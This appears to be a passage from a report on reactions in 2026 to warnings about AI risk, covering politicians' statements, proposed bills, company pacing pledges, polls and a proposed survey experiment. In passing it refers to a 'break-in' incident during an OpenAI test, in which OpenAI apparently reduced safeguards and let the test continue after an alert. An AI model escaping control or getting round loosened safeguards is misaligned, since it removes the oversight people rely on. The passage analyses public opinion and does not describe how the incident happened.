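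In September the insiders' warnings drew quick replies from politicians. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". President Trump, asked whether he was concerned about extinction, said, "No, I don't have any", and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was not a reply to him, and formally unveiled it on the 23rd. Neither their bill nor Lieu and Moran's had become law by early December.

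Companies moved a little further. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, though a small one beside the danger that Hubinger described.

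SmarterArticles concludes that the public did nothing, but its best evidence predates the warnings. Only about 300 people joined the largest protest yet held over AI safety, in London in February 2026, and Gallup did not include AI in a list of sixteen national worries in its March survey. Nobody seems to have made a similar count since.

Lack of public support probably did not hold the bills back. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in October about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. Engagious found in its first round that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they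 feared a catastrophe. More fear might therefore add few supporters, but it could make existing ones care enough to vote on the issue, which only 6 per cent of voters seemed ready to do in June.

### Telling the two warnings apart

Annenberg's two surveys came before both OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation, and the September polls came after both. The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in probably made insiders easier to believe, and insiders told the public what the break-in meant. Opposition to data centres was also growing throughout this period.

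Researchers could estimate the effect of the break-in alone by comparing two groups in the Rutgers survey, which questioned 5,154 people between 5 July and 1 August. The first group answered before OpenAI's disclosure, and the second answered between 22 and 27 July, before the letter. If the interviews were spread evenly, the groups contain about 2,900 and 1,100 people, and a difference of less than about 3.5 points could be chance. Most of Engagious' participants had still not heard of the incident in August. If a third of Americans had heard of it by late July and it made 10 per cent of them newly worried, the share of worried Americans would rise by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

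Annenberg could also go back to its panel, 93 per cent of whom took part in both rounds, and ask which of the two events each person had heard about. People who follow AI news differ from people who don't, but the earlier answers would show what each person thought beforehand. This would work only for questions Annenberg had already asked, such as those about regulation, and it had not asked about human survival.

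An experiment would separate the effects of the two warnings. Researchers would recruit people who had heard of neither event and randomly assign them to read an account of the break-in, Coxon's warning, both or neither. Everyone would then answer the same questions about the danger, limits on AI and how important the issue is compared with others, and again a month later. To be reasonably sure of detecting a 5-point difference between any two groups, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each. If the group that read both changed by more than the combined changes of the groups that read only one, that would show that an event makes testimony more convincing.

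The account of the break-in should come in two versions, one explaining that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and let the test continue after an alert. Engagious' short version horrified people, and it would be useful to know whether they stay worried about AI after hearing the explanation or become angry with OpenAI instead.
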